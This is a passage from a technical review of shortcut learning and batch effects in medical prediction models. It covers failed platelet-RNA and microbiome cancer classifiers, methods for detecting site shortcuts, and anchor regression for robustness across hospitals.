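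The team trained two classifiers on 337 of the women and tested them on the remaining 141. The first was a support vector machine with 1,749 features, which followed the protocol of the earlier studies. The second was an elastic net, a regression that penalises large weights, with 963 features. Both reached an AUC of 0.85 on the test set.

However, the hospitals had not contributed cases and controls evenly. Most controls came from the VU University Medical Center in Amsterdam, while most cases came from the Netherlands Cancer Institute and Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. In one of the team's later analyses, the VU center has 6 cases and 149 controls, and the Boston hospital has 94 cases and no controls. If these were all the women from the two hospitals, ranking the whole study population by hospital alone, with the other four hospitals as a single group, gives an AUC of about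 0.89, which is higher than either classifier achieved.

RNA levels also differed by hospital, which explained on average 19% of the variance in a gene's activity, compared with 14% for cancer status. The genes that differed most between hospitals were involved in platelet activation, even when Liefaard and colleagues compared only controls or only cases. Platelets become more active the longer they wait in the tube, and the protocol allowed up to 48 hours before isolation. The Netherlands Cancer Institute usually took two to six hours and the VU center 12 to 24, and the two also used different tube sizes (10 and 6 millilitres). Liefaard and colleagues could not test whether these differences caused the effect, because some hospitals had not recorded processing times.

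For external validation, the team used 37 new cases and 36 controls of similar age, all from the Netherlands Cancer Institute. The laboratory did not know which samples came from patients, and an independent third party matched the predictions to the diagnoses afterwards. With only one hospital in the test, recognising the hospital was no longer of any use:

| Classifier | Internal AUC | External AUC |
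|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Elastic net | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Elastic net, RUV correction | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Elastic net, ComBat correction | 0.59 | 0.63 |

The confidence intervals for the first two external results (0.42 to 0.69 and 0.40 to 0.68) include 0.5, so neither classifier was shown to be better than guessing. The new set contained fewer women with metastatic cancer, but this can explain only a small part of the drop, since the internal AUC for early-stage cancer was 0.81.

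RUV and ComBat are standard batch-correction methods meant to subtract the hospital's contribution from the measurements. RUV left much of the hospital effect in place, because it avoids removing anything correlated with the diagnosis. ComBat removed the visible grouping by hospital, and the internal AUC fell to 0.59. The team concluded that ComBat had also removed biological signal, but there may have been little signal to lose. Hospital and diagnosis overlapped too much in these data to tell. Training on corrected data improved the external AUC by less than 0.1, which could easily be chance in a test of 73 women.

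The hospital shortcut was not the only problem. The team also trained an elastic net on samples from the Netherlands Cancer Institute alone, so it could not learn differences between hospitals. Its AUC on new samples from the same institute was 0.62. On the samples from Boston and the VU center, it labelled all 100 cases and 146 of the 149 controls as cancer. Samples collected later at the same hospital differed from the earlier ones, again most clearly in platelet activation. The genes that mattered most to the classifiers were also not those most strongly associated with cancer. The platelet RNA may therefore contain too little information about early breast cancer for any classifier to work.

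Earlier platelet studies reported much better results. One detected cancer with 96% accuracy and another detected late-stage lung cancer with 88% accuracy, but both figures came from internal validation. Liefaard and colleagues note that hospitals were also unevenly distributed between cases and controls in the lung cancer study's training data, although less so than in their own data.

### Pooled immunotherapy cohorts

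Researchers also pool public datasets on immune checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that help the immune system attack tumours. Many patients do not respond to these drugs, and several small studies have linked response to gut bacteria. In *Cohort Effects, Not Treatment Response, Dominate Public Immunotherapy Cohorts*, Garg (2026) tested whether pooling such studies helps predict response. The paper is a preprint by a single author at a Californian high school and extends a paper accepted for a conference workshop. Garg used the same software to process the raw sequences from four cohorts, with 283 patients in total, and added the cohorts one at a time.

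Garg measured how much of the variation in gut bacteria goes with treatment response and how much with the cohort. His measure, R², compares the squared distances between samples within groups with those in the whole dataset:

R² = 1 − SS_within / SS_total

An R² of 0.10 means that the grouping explains 10% of the variation, but even random groups explain some of it. Randomly shuffling the labels of n patients in g groups gives an expected SS_within of SS_total × (n − g)/(n − 1), so the expected R² is (g − 1)/(n − 1). For two groups and 39 patients, this chance baseline is 1/38, or 2.6%.

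| Patients | Cohorts | Response R² | By chance | Cohort R² | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 1 | 2.67% | 2.63% | – | – |
| 79 | 2 | 1.10% | 1.28% | 8.49% | 1.28% |
| 118 | 3 | 0.68% | 0.85% | 7.68% | 1.71% |
| 283 | 4 | 0.39% | 0.35% | 10.56% | 1.06% |

Response never explained significantly more variance than chance, while cohort explained 6.0 to 9.5 percentage points more than chance. In an earlier version of the paper, Garg interpreted the fall in response R² from 2.67% to 0.39% as a loss of biological signal through pooling. He later corrected this, because the chance baseline falls by the same amount as patients are added.

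A common protocol did not remove the problem. The largest cohort, with 165 patients, came from a single study that recruited at five sites. In this cohort, recruiting site explained 7.0 percentage points more of the variation than expected by chance, while treatment response explained only 0.05 more. Simulations suggest that a cohort of this size would probably have revealed a response effect of 0.8 percentage points, but a smaller effect could have gone unnoticed. The measure also describes the whole bacterial community, so it can miss an effect limited to a few species.

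These results do not show that a model used the cohort as a shortcut. The share of responders ranged from 38% to 63% across cohorts, so ranking patients by cohort alone would give an AUC of about 0.60. Garg's main classifiers, which he trained after subtracting each cohort's average, reached AUCs of 0.51 to 0.54 on the full pool. He compared six ways of handling cohort differences, and none recovered a signal. In an early attempt, he applied batch correction to all the data before splitting it for cross-validation and got an AUC of 0.995. He discarded that result because information about the test patients had leaked into training.

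Garg also simulated pooling with known effects. With three cohorts of 40 patients, pooled models reliably outperformed a model trained on one cohort with no cohort effect only when treatment response explained 10% of the variation, the largest value he tried. At 10%, they did so with or without batch correction. At 5% the results were mixed, and at 2.7% pooling rarely helped. The simulation favoured pooling because it assumed that each bacterium has the same relation to treatment response in every cohort.

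He turned the variance comparison into a command-line tool called batch_detector. It recommends against pooling if the response effect is not significant, the cohort's R² is more than four times the response's, or this ratio is unusually high compared with shuffled labels. He also tested it on four colorectal cancer cohorts with 570 samples. Disease status had a small but significant effect, with an R² of 0.0062 against 0.0018 by chance. The cohort had an R² of 0.245 against 0.005 by chance, so the tool recommended against pooling.

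It is unclear whether that advice was right. The check did not test a pooled colorectal model on a new cohort, and Garg describes the cutoffs as rules of thumb. In his own simulation, whether pooling succeeded did not depend on the ratio between the two effects. The tool's result also does not account for how strongly the cohort predicts the outcome, so it does not measure the risk of a shortcut.

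### Microbes in The Cancer Genome Atlas

The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), the source of many tissue slides in the pathology studies, also contains DNA and RNA sequences from thousands of tumours. In *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* (2020), a team led by Rob Knight at the University of California San Diego searched these sequences for traces of microbes. The team reported distinctive microbial signatures in the tissue and blood of patients with most major types of cancer, and proposed a diagnostic test based on them. Most of its models were 95% to 100% accurate. The paper was cited about 600 times and helped launch a biotech company, Micronoma.

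Gihawi, Ge and colleagues became suspicious because many of the models relied on organisms that do not live in people. Their reanalysis of the data, *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (2023), reported two errors.

The first problem was that many human reads were counted as bacterial. Knight's team had started with the reads that did not match a human reference genome, but these still included more than a million human reads in an average sample. The team then compared the reads with a database of microbial genomes. The database did not include the human genome, and some of its unfinished bacterial genomes contained stretches of human DNA that earlier researchers had mislabelled, so many human reads matched bacteria. In bladder cancer, for example, the original analysis had found an average of 560,000 *Streptococcus* reads per sample, and the reanalysis found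 36.

The second error arose during normalisation. Several centres had sequenced the TCGA samples on different platforms, and Knight's team used a method called Voom-SNM to remove the resulting differences. Gihawi and colleagues found that only one of the 17,625 samples contained any reads from *Hepandensovirus*, a shrimp virus, and that sample was not an adrenal tumour. After normalisation, however, 71 of the 79 adrenal tumours had exactly the same value for the virus, 3.078874655, and only 77 other samples in the dataset had a value that low. A model could therefore use this value to recognise 90% of adrenal tumours, and the virus was the most important feature in one of the original models for adrenal cancer.

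To test how well a classifier could perform on such values alone, Gihawi and colleagues selected 12,803 tumours and 66 groups of microbes for which every original count was zero, so the original counts could not distinguish one cancer from another. They replaced the zeros with the normalised values and ran the original team's code. Across 32 cancer types, median sensitivity was 0.94 and median specificity was 0.90. For 14 types, the AUC was at least as high as in the original study.

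Gihawi and colleagues could not determine which step had introduced the information. Zhu and colleagues point to the sequencing centres, because ten tumour types, including adrenal cancer, came only from the University of North Carolina. Correcting for the centre therefore also changed these types in a characteristic way. This can only be part of the explanation, because a shared centre does not distinguish adrenal tumours from the other nine types.

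Knight's team defended its conclusion in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, 2024). It stressed that the normalisation had never received the cancer type as an input. It also trained new models within each of seven sequencing centres, so that differences between centres could not help the models. Models using the raw counts and those using the normalised values had equivalent AUCs and tended to rely on the same microbes.

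This is good evidence that normalisation did not create all of the signal, but it doesn't show that the signal came from microbes, because Gihawi and colleagues had found that the raw counts consisted largely of human reads. The team responded by removing human reads more thoroughly, partly with its critics' own procedure, and reported that the signatures remained. Contamination that differed between cancer types could still produce this result.

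In *Compositional transformations can reasonably introduce phenotype-associated values into sparse features*, Austin and Korem (2025), who also co-wrote the team's defence, questioned the inference from the table of zeros. Their example is the centred log-ratio, a common transformation that divides each count by the geometric mean of its sample and takes the logarithm. Because zero has no logarithm, analysts first add a small number, such as 1, to every count. Take a sample with counts of 0, 9 and 99. After adding 1, the geometric mean of 1, 10 and 100 is 10, so the zero becomes ln(1/10) = −2.3. In a sample with counts of 0, 99 and 9,999, the geometric mean is 100 and the zero becomes −4.6. If the other microbes differ between two cancers, the transformed zeros will differ too, even though the calculation uses one sample at a time and so cannot leak information from others.

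Voom-SNM resembles this transformation, so disease-related values in place of zeros do not by themselves prove a leak. But the transformed zeros depend on the other counts in the sample, so if those counts are mostly misclassified human reads, the transformed zeros carry the same error.

*Nature* retracted the 2020 paper on 26 June 2024. Its notice, quoted in Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA* (2024), cites both the critique and the defence. Expert reviewers had confirmed that some findings were affected and "the corresponding conclusions are no longer supported". All the authors agreed to the retraction, though Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science* reports that Knight maintained the major conclusions were true.

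By then, more than a dozen other studies had used the data. One of them had predicted cancer survival and drug response from the normalised values. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin (2025) explain in their *Retraction Note* that they repeated the analysis with an updated procedure, could not reproduce their results and withdrew the paper.

Some links between microbes and cancer hold up in the same collection. Zhu and colleagues cite a stricter reanalysis in which human papillomavirus, an established cause of cervical cancer, was still the most abundant microbe in cervical tumours. *Fusobacterium* was more common in colorectal tumours than in normal tissue, as earlier studies had found. *Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent reliability* found many widely reported associations statistically unreliable, but also singled out the bacterium *Streptococcus anginosus*,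 which made oral cancer cells grow faster in the laboratory.

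## How can a shortcut be detected before a model reaches new patients?

Developers can start looking for a shortcut with only the training data and a record of where each patient came from. Such tests show whether a shortcut is available. Developers need further experiments to show that a model uses it, and data from patients at other sites to measure how much the shortcut harms its performance.

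### Recognising the site

The simplest test is to train a separate model to predict the site from the same inputs. Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, applied it to 103,438 ECGs from five sources in China, the United States and Europe. The largest source supplied 42% of the recordings, so a classifier that always predicted that source would be 42% accurate, and only higher accuracy points to differences between the sources. The team also tried the diagnoses alone as input, because a classifier can distinguish sources by their mix of diseases even if the ECG machines leave no trace in the data.

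Differences in disease rates can make an artifact seem present when none exists. In *Data AUDIT*, Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) randomly labelled some skin-lesion photographs as having an invented artifact, choosing malignant lesions more often, but left the images unchanged. Networks still predicted the label well above chance because they recognised malignancy. Likewise, in the two-hospital example, a model that diagnosed the disease perfectly could identify the right hospital for 80% of patients even if the machines left no trace.

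The solution is to compare patients with the same diagnosis. Pavlak and colleagues compute the conditional mutual information

I(Â; A | Y) = H(Â | Y) − H(Â | A, Y)

where A is the actual attribute (such as the site), Â the network's prediction of it, Y the diagnosis and H the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The result is zero if, among patients with the same diagnosis, the prediction carries no information about the attribute. For the invented artifact it was indistinguishable from zero. It still picked up nearly imperceptible noise that the team had added to other images.

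This comparison can mislead when the model predicts a later event from its causes. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of trauma and a disease that both raise the risk of death but are unrelated in the full group of patients. Among patients who died, those without trauma are more likely to have had the disease, so the two are associated in that group. For such tasks, the team measures how well the inputs predict the attribute without splitting patients by outcome.

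Another test is to check whether a model's internal features encode the site, usually by training a simple classifier to predict the site from them. A positive result doesn't prove that the model uses the site in its predictions. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* reports that how strongly a model encodes a patient attribute, such as age, is a poor measure of how much the model relies on it. The researchers instead trained a series of models that encoded the attribute to different degrees, and checked whether the fairness of the predictions changed with the strength of the encoding.

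*SHORTKIT-ML* describes a software package that runs more than 20 detectors on a model's embeddings. Its developers tested 12 of them on artificial embeddings with a few dimensions shifted between two groups of patients. When there was no shift, three detectors still gave a false alarm every time, so the developers count how many detectors flag a shortcut. Requiring seven of the 12 eliminated the false alarms but missed the smallest shift tested, 0.2 standard deviations, which only five detectors flagged. A shift of that size across hundreds of genes is enough to identify a hospital.

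The package's developers tested several models' embeddings of real chest X-rays for traces of sex, age and race. Of the ten detectors left after excluding the three unreliable ones, three to five detected sex in CheXpert images and two or three did in MIMIC-CXR images. Simple classifiers detected sex but missed race, which some other detectors flagged. The developers did not test for traces of the hospital, so it is unknown how well the package detects them in real images.

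### Predicting the outcome from the site

A complementary test is to predict the outcome from the site, machine or date alone. In the two-hospital example, ranking patients by hospital gives an AUC of 0.80. A high AUC, like this one or the 0.861 in the pneumonia study, means that a shortcut would improve a model's predictions if the medical inputs reveal the site. An AUC near 0.5, as for the Swedish ECG machines, means that identifying the recorded site, machine or date would improve them little.

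Drenkow and colleagues combine both tests in a tool called G-AUDIT. It scores each recorded attribute for *detectability*, which is how well a network can predict the attribute from the inputs, and for *utility*, which is how much the attribute reveals about the outcome:

I(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

In the two-hospital example, half of all patients are diseased, so the uncertainty about a patient's diagnosis is 1 bit. Knowing the hospital reduces this to 0.722 bits, so the hospital's utility is 0.278 bits. G-AUDIT also rescales the scores and adjusts them for chance.

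The team applied the tool to ISIC 2019, which contains 25,331 skin-lesion images. The attributes with the highest combined scores were the year of collection and the original height and width of the image. Their utility was about 0.05, compared with 0.035 for age and 0.003 for sex. Their detectability was between 0.86 and 0.89, compared with 0.11 for age and 0.17 for sex. Height and width are probably proxies for the camera or clinic. The networks could still predict the original dimensions after the team resized every image to the same size.

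In a dataset of 34,386 intensive care patients, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an absent temperature reading. This is expected because missing values appear directly in the inputs. An absent reading may reflect the patient's condition or the local routine, and the detectability scores don't distinguish the two, so a clinician has to decide which attributes are legitimate predictors. The tool also can't assess an attribute that nobody recorded.

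The best evidence that such scores predict how much a model relies on an artifact comes from the earlier Data AUDIT experiments. Pavlak and colleagues planted visible artifacts in the skin images, linked them to malignancy to varying degrees and trained diagnostic models on the result. They tested the models on images in which the link was reversed. The audit detected the artifact in 32 of 36 combinations, and the four misses all involved mild image compression that had almost no effect on the diagnostic models. Among artifacts with the same utility, the more detectable ones caused larger drops in performance, with rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.80.

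Researchers cannot change a real attribute, such as the clinic, in a patient's image, so Drenkow and colleagues estimate a worst case. They add a fully visible mark with the same utility as the real attribute, train a model and reverse the mark in the test images. For the riskiest attributes, this lowered the AUC by about 0.2 in the skin data and by up to 0.2 in the intensive care data. The actual loss should usually be smaller, because a new hospital would rarely reverse a correlation completely and real attributes are harder to detect than the mark.

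### Accuracy without the clinical signal

Another way to expose a shortcut is to destroy the medically meaningful part of the data and test whether a model can still predict the outcome. Ong Ly and colleagues did this with 13 datasets of X-rays, CT scans, ECGs, lung sound recordings and hospital discharge summaries from 207,487 patients.

The team randomly rearranged the pixels of each image, the time points of each ECG lead and sound recording, and the words and letters of each text. A shuffled X-ray looks like static to a radiologist, but it contains exactly as many dark and bright pixels as before. The team trained a new model on the shuffled data, with a fresh shuffle in every pass, and tested it on shuffled held-out patients. Any AUC above 0.5 had to come from features that survive shuffling, such as overall brightness or contrast. The team treated this excess as the contribution of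 shortcuts and subtracted it from the ordinary internal result:

estimated outside AUC = internal AUC − (shuffled AUC − 0.5)

The estimate needs no outside data, but the team had matching outside datasets to check it against. These are eight of the 11 comparisons:

| Training data | Outside data | Internal AUC | Shuffled AUC | Estimated outside AUC | Actual outside AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
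| MIMIC-CXR X-rays | CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| CheXpert X-rays | MIMIC-CXR | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| MIMIC-CXR and NIH X-rays | CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Public COVID-19 X-rays | Toronto hospitals | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Diagnostic lung CT | Radiotherapy planning CT | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| PTB-XL ECGs | Russian hospital | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
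| Public lung sounds | Jordanian hospital | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| MIMIC-III discharge summaries | Toronto hospitals | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

On average, internal testing overstated the external AUC by 0.20, while the estimate understated it by 0.04. The estimate's average absolute error was about 0.05, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel in the 0.04 figure. The estimate was closer than the internal AUC to the external AUC in eight of the 11 comparisons. For the CheXpert model, which lost little accuracy elsewhere, the internal AUC was closer.

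Pooling datasets did not remove the problem. The network trained on both MIMIC-CXR and NIH images reached 0.69 on CheXpert, slightly less than the 0.73 from MIMIC-CXR alone. Ong Ly and colleagues suggest that a network may first identify the dataset and then use the shortcuts that work in it.

The team also tested the shuffled models on shuffled outside data to check that they had learned artifacts. Their average AUC was 0.52, so almost nothing they had learned carried over. The ECG model was an exception, with an AUC of 0.60, and its outside estimate was also the worst. One of its two target conditions was an enlarged heart muscle, which can raise the voltages on an ECG. Shuffling preserves the distribution of voltages, so part of its shuffled AUC of 0.88 may reflect the disease.

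Conversely, shuffling pixels destroys any shortcut that depends on position or shape. For example, the higher collarbones in the COVID-19 images would barely change the count of dark and bright pixels. For such cases, Ong Ly and colleagues suggest other ways to remove the disease signal, such as covering the lungs when testing a pneumonia model.

The subtraction is a rule of thumb. In the two-hospital example, suppose that shuffling destroys the biomarker but preserves the machine signature. With an internal AUC of 0.864 and a shuffled AUC of 0.80, the formula gives an estimate of 0.564. The model's AUC at the third hospital was 0.60 when patients were assigned to machines at random and 0.26 when the correlation was reversed. The estimate can therefore be too low or too high, and the team warns that it is not a lower bound.

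### Random genes and permuted diagnoses

For gene measurements, which have no spatial or temporal order to destroy, researchers can instead replace the genes that a test uses with random ones. Kolev, Naskinova and colleagues (2026), in *What a Near-Perfect AUROC Does Not Show*, did this for a blood test for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They selected ten genes by comparing 242 sepsis patients with 42 healthy volunteers. The finished model then had an AUC of 1.000 on 28 patients with septic shock and 25 healthy volunteers from another hospital, whose samples were measured on a different microarray.

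To test whether chance could explain the original result, the team randomly reassigned the diagnoses in the training data and repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times. None of the resulting models matched the original result, so the procedure had found a real association between the blood measurements and the diagnosis.

A model that relies on a batch effect would also pass this test, because reassigning the diagnoses breaks their link with the batch as well as with the biology. A stricter version would reassign diagnoses only within each site. In the two-hospital example, this would preserve the 80% and 20% disease rates, so a model could still reach an AUC of 0.80 from the signature alone. The original model's AUC of 0.864 would be only 0.064 higher.

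Comparison with random genes showed that the perfect AUC is only weak evidence for these ten genes in particular. Of 2,000 random sets of ten genes, fitted in the same way, 12.5% did at least as well as the selected set in the outside cohort, and the average AUC of the random sets was 0.960. When the team drew the random sets from the 300 genes that differed most between sepsis patients and healthy volunteers, 67.6% did at least as well. Sepsis changes so much in the blood that 83% of all the genes differed significantly between the two groups.

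Doctors need to distinguish sepsis from other critical illness. When Kolev and colleagues repeated the selection and tested the models against 75 intensive care patients without an infection, the AUC was 0.730. At the standard threshold of 50%, the models labelled 70 of these 75 patients as septic.

Kolev and colleagues also checked for a batch shortcut within the training data. The laboratory had scanned samples on 14 dates, but samples from healthy volunteers on only seven of them. Among sepsis patients alone, gene activity predicted the scan date no better than chance. On the seven shared dates, the ten genes still completely separated sepsis patients from healthy volunteers, so scan date does not explain the result. However, the data had been corrected for batch before publication, and the team could not determine whether that correction had exaggerated the differences between diagnoses.

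### Leaving one site out

Leinonen and colleagues also measured how well leave-one-site-out validation predicts performance at a new site. They set aside one of their five ECG sources as the new site. They estimated performance there from the other four, once with random splits and once by leaving out each of the four in turn. They then trained a model on all four, tested it on the fifth and compared the result with the two estimates.

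The table summarizes the errors across the five choices of new site. The AUC is an average over the diagnoses. A positive mean error means the estimates were too high on average. The typical error (the root mean square) also reflects how much the estimates vary.

| Model | Random splits, mean error | Random splits, typical error | One source left out, mean error | One source left out, typical error |
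|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network | +0.112 | 0.159 | −0.006 | 0.137 |
| Transformer | +0.040 | 0.048 | −0.030 | 0.045 |
| Logistic regression | +0.047 | 0.062 | +0.001 | 0.045 |
| Boosted trees | +0.068 | 0.076 | +0.004 | 0.026 |

Random splits overestimated the AUC for all four models. Testing on a left-out source nearly removed the average error, but a single estimate could still be far off. For the residual network, the typical error shrank only from 0.159 to 0.137. Five sources are too few to estimate these errors precisely.

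The method tends to underestimate the final model's performance slightly, because each test model learns from one site fewer. With only two sites, it can greatly overestimate performance. In the two-hospital example, every patient at hospital A has the same signature, so a model trained only there can learn only from the biomarker. Its AUC at hospital B is 0.70, and a model trained at B has the same AUC at A. The final model, trained on both hospitals, learns the signature and has an AUC of only 0.60 at the third hospital. Each round of training must include at least two sites to expose a shortcut based on differences between sites.

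Developers should also calculate the AUC separately at each excluded site. In the same example, the model trained at hospital A, where most patients are diseased, assigns high risks to everyone at B, while the model trained at B assigns low risks to everyone at A. When these predictions are pooled, every patient at B ranks above every patient at A and the AUC is 0.26, even though both models rank patients equally well within a hospital.

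### Patients from outside

External validation tests the final model on outside patients, whose data must not influence how the model is built or how the data are prepared. Large differences between datasets tempt researchers to break this rule. When Kolev and colleagues combined their two sepsis datasets, which dataset a sample came from explained 31.1% of the variation in gene activity, and sepsis explained 12.5%. Some of the variation is counted in both figures because the datasets contained different proportions of sepsis patients.

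Comparing people with the same diagnosis avoids that overlap. Among healthy volunteers, the dataset explained 81.1% of the variation. Within the training dataset, sepsis explained 26.2%. The hospital, laboratory and volunteers changed along with the microarray, so the 81.1% cannot be attributed to the microarray alone. It is also a share of a smaller total, because healthy people vary less than a mixture of healthy and critically ill people.

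The team chose not to apply a correction fitted to both datasets, although one could have reduced these differences. Such a correction uses the outside patients' measurements to decide how to adjust the data, so these patients are no longer new to the model. The apparent accuracy in the outside cohort may then rise without the model becoming more useful at the next hospital. The team instead used only the 9,983 genes that both microarrays measure, scaled them by the averages and spreads of the training data, and fixed the model before applying it to the outside cohort.

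Even this careful validation could not rule out a shortcut common to both datasets. In the outside cohort, age and sex alone distinguished sepsis patients from healthy volunteers with an AUC of 0.884, so a model that recognised older patients by their blood would have appeared to detect sepsis well. Age and sex distinguished sepsis patients from intensive care patients without an infection with an AUC of only 0.542. The COVID-19 models could similarly have used sex and patient positioning as shortcuts shared across datasets.

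Patients at an outside site can also be easier to classify. In the ECG study, models trained on the other sources scored highest at Shandong Provincial Hospital, where almost 60% of the recordings were normal, and some scored higher there than in internal validation. Ong Ly and colleagues likewise found that X-ray models consistently transferred more easily to the NIH images, possibly because the cases were less complex. A good result at one outside site may therefore reflect that site's patients more than the model.

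## What do residual dependence penalties compute?

Residual penalties add a measure of statistical dependence to the average error, or replace the error with that measure. Their two designs differ in which variable the residuals should be independent of.

One type of residual dependence penalty discourages a model's errors from depending on its inputs. Greenfeld and Shalit (2020), in *Robust Learning with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion*, use this design to train models whose errors have the same distribution whatever the inputs are. The other type penalizes dependence on the site or another variable from outside the model, such as the year of admission. Anchor regression and the later method HSIC-X aim for errors that look alike at every hospital. They need each patient's hospital only during training, so the finished model can be used at a hospital that has no label.

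If the inputs identify the site perfectly, errors that are independent of the inputs are also independent of the site. But errors can be independent of the site and still depend on the inputs. For example, a model that overestimates risk in old patients and underestimates it in young ones has errors that depend on age, yet those errors can have the same distribution at two hospitals with the same mix of ages.

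### A penalty on each site's average error

Anchor regression is the simplest method of the second kind. An *anchor* is a variable that divides the patients into different circumstances and that nothing else in the data affects, such as the site, the batch or the time period. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, fit a linear model by minimising

Σᵢ rᵢ² + (γ − 1) × Σᵢ (Pr)ᵢ²

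Here rᵢ is the residual of patient i, and (Pr)ᵢ is the part of it that a linear regression on the anchor can predict. The number γ sets the strength of the penalty, and γ = 1 gives ordinary least squares.

When the anchor is a site label, the best prediction of a patient's residual is the average residual at that patient's site. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, therefore write the objective as

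Σᵢ rᵢ² + (γ − 1) × Σₑ nₑ r̄ₑ²

where nₑ is the number of patients at site e and r̄ₑ their mean residual. Suppose a model of blood lactate predicts 0.2 too low on average at one hospital with 100 patients and 0.2 too high at another with 100. The last sum is then 100 × 0.04 + 100 × 0.04 = 8. If the residuals average zero at both hospitals, the sum is zero, however large the individual errors are and even if the model got there by recognising the hospital.

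The fit needs no special software. After centring every variable on its overall mean, the analyst multiplies each site's average by √γ, leaves differences between patients at the same site unchanged, and runs ordinary least squares. With γ = 4, a hospital whose patients average 3 units above the overall mean moves to 6 units above it. Differences between sites then weigh more in the fit than differences within a site. At γ = 0, only differences within sites remain. As γ grows without limit, only differences between site averages count, and the fit becomes what economists call two-stage least squares.

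Rothenhäusler and colleagues work through a small example. X could be the activity of one gene, Y that of another, H an unmeasured gene that regulates both, and A the batch, which is either −1 or 1:

X = A + H + noise

Y = X + 2H + noise

H and both noise terms are independent with variance 1. Raising X by one unit raises Y by one unit, so the causal slope is 1. However, a high X also suggests a high H, and least squares exploits this with a slope of 1.67. For a given γ the slope is (4 + γ)/(2 + γ). If a new batch shifts X by an amount t, a model with slope b has an expected squared error of

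(1 + t²)(b − 1)² + (3 − b)² + 1

which gives these values:

| γ | Slope | Error at t = 0 | Error at t = 1.8 | Error at t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 6.24 | 19.00 |
| 1 (least squares) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 10.33 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 5.33 |
| no limit | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The causal slope has the same error whatever the shift, but that error is relatively high when the new batch resembles the old ones. A moderate penalty loses some accuracy on batches like the old ones and has the lowest error for medium shifts.

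The team's main theorem turns this pattern into a guarantee. In a linear system, the anchor objective (averaged over patients) is exactly the worst expected squared error over a set of possible shifts. Write M for the matrix that records how far the anchor moves each variable. The set contains every shift v with

vvᵀ ≼ γ M E[AAᵀ] Mᵀ

where ≼ means that the right side minus the left has no negative eigenvalues. In words, the new site may differ in the directions in which the training sites already differ from one another, by up to √γ times as much. In the example, γ = 5 covers every shift of X up to √5, or about 2.24, where the training batches sit at −1 and 1.

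The guarantee assumes that all relations are linear, that a new site adds a constant to some variables without changing the equations, and that the noise has the same distribution at every site. It also assumes that the shift lies in a direction along which the training sites vary. Two sites vary along only one direction, and six sites along at most five independent directions, so the shift at a new hospital with an unfamiliar kind of scanner may fall outside the set the guarantee covers, whatever the value of γ.

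The anchor is allowed to affect the outcome directly or through hidden causes, whereas two-stage least squares needs an anchor that affects the outcome only through the inputs. As a result, a large γ need not lead to the causal slope. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) constructs an example, with the site as the anchor, in which it does not. This may not matter for prediction, since the worst-case guarantee still holds.

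Choosing γ means guessing how much more the new hospital differs from the training hospitals than they differ from each other. Londschien and colleagues mark the value one would choose by leave-one-site-out validation. They warn that this value, which suits a new hospital similar to the training sites, may be too small for a very different one.

### Yes-or-no outcomes and decision trees

Squared error is a more natural loss for a lactate level than for a diagnosis. *Distributional Anchor Regression* (2021) extends the penalty to other outcomes by replacing the ordinary residual with a *score residual*, the rate at which the log-likelihood of a patient's actual outcome changes as the model's score for that patient increases. In a linear model with normal noise, this is the ordinary residual. In the common Cox model for survival times, it is the martingale residual, which is the number of events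 a patient had minus the expected number under the model.

For yes-or-no outcomes, Londschien and colleagues use a probit model, in which a score f gives a risk of Φ(f), with Φ the cumulative normal distribution and φ its density. The score residual is

φ(f)/Φ(f) for a diseased patient

−φ(f)/(1 − Φ(f)) for a healthy one

At a predicted risk of 0.7, these residuals are 0.50 and −1.16, while the ordinary residuals would be 0.3 and −0.7. If 70% of such patients have the disease, the average is 0.7 × 0.497 − 0.3 × 1.159 = 0, so a site where the predicted risks are correct still contributes nothing to the penalty. The more usual logistic model would keep the ordinary residual, but adding the penalty would make the loss non-convex, and the team needed a convex loss for stable updates in its tree-based version.

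That version, *anchor boosting*, builds a prediction from many small decision trees:

1. Start with the average outcome as the prediction for everybody.
2. Compute for each patient the target rᵢ + (γ − 1) r̄ₑ, the patient's own residual plus γ − 1 times the mean residual of the site.
3. Fit a small tree that predicts these targets from the patient's inputs.
4. Reset the value in each leaf of the tree to the one that minimises the penalised loss.
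5. Add a tenth of the tree to the prediction and go back to step 2.

These are the steps for a continuous outcome. For a diagnosis, the first prediction is a probit score, step 2 uses the gradient of the probit loss, and step 4 takes one approximate step towards the minimum.

With γ = 5, a patient with a residual of 0.3 at a site with a mean residual of 0.1 has a target of 0.7. At a site with a mean residual of −0.1, the same patient has a target of −0.1. Predictions at this second site are too high on average, so the next tree tends to lower the patient's prediction even though it was already too low. The tree uses only the inputs, so it also changes the predictions for similar patients at other sites.

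Step 4 is essential, because training an earlier version with simpler leaf values diverged whenever γ was 50 or more, even with very small steps. Training the final version on a million observations with 100 features takes 30 to 60 seconds on a 32-core machine.

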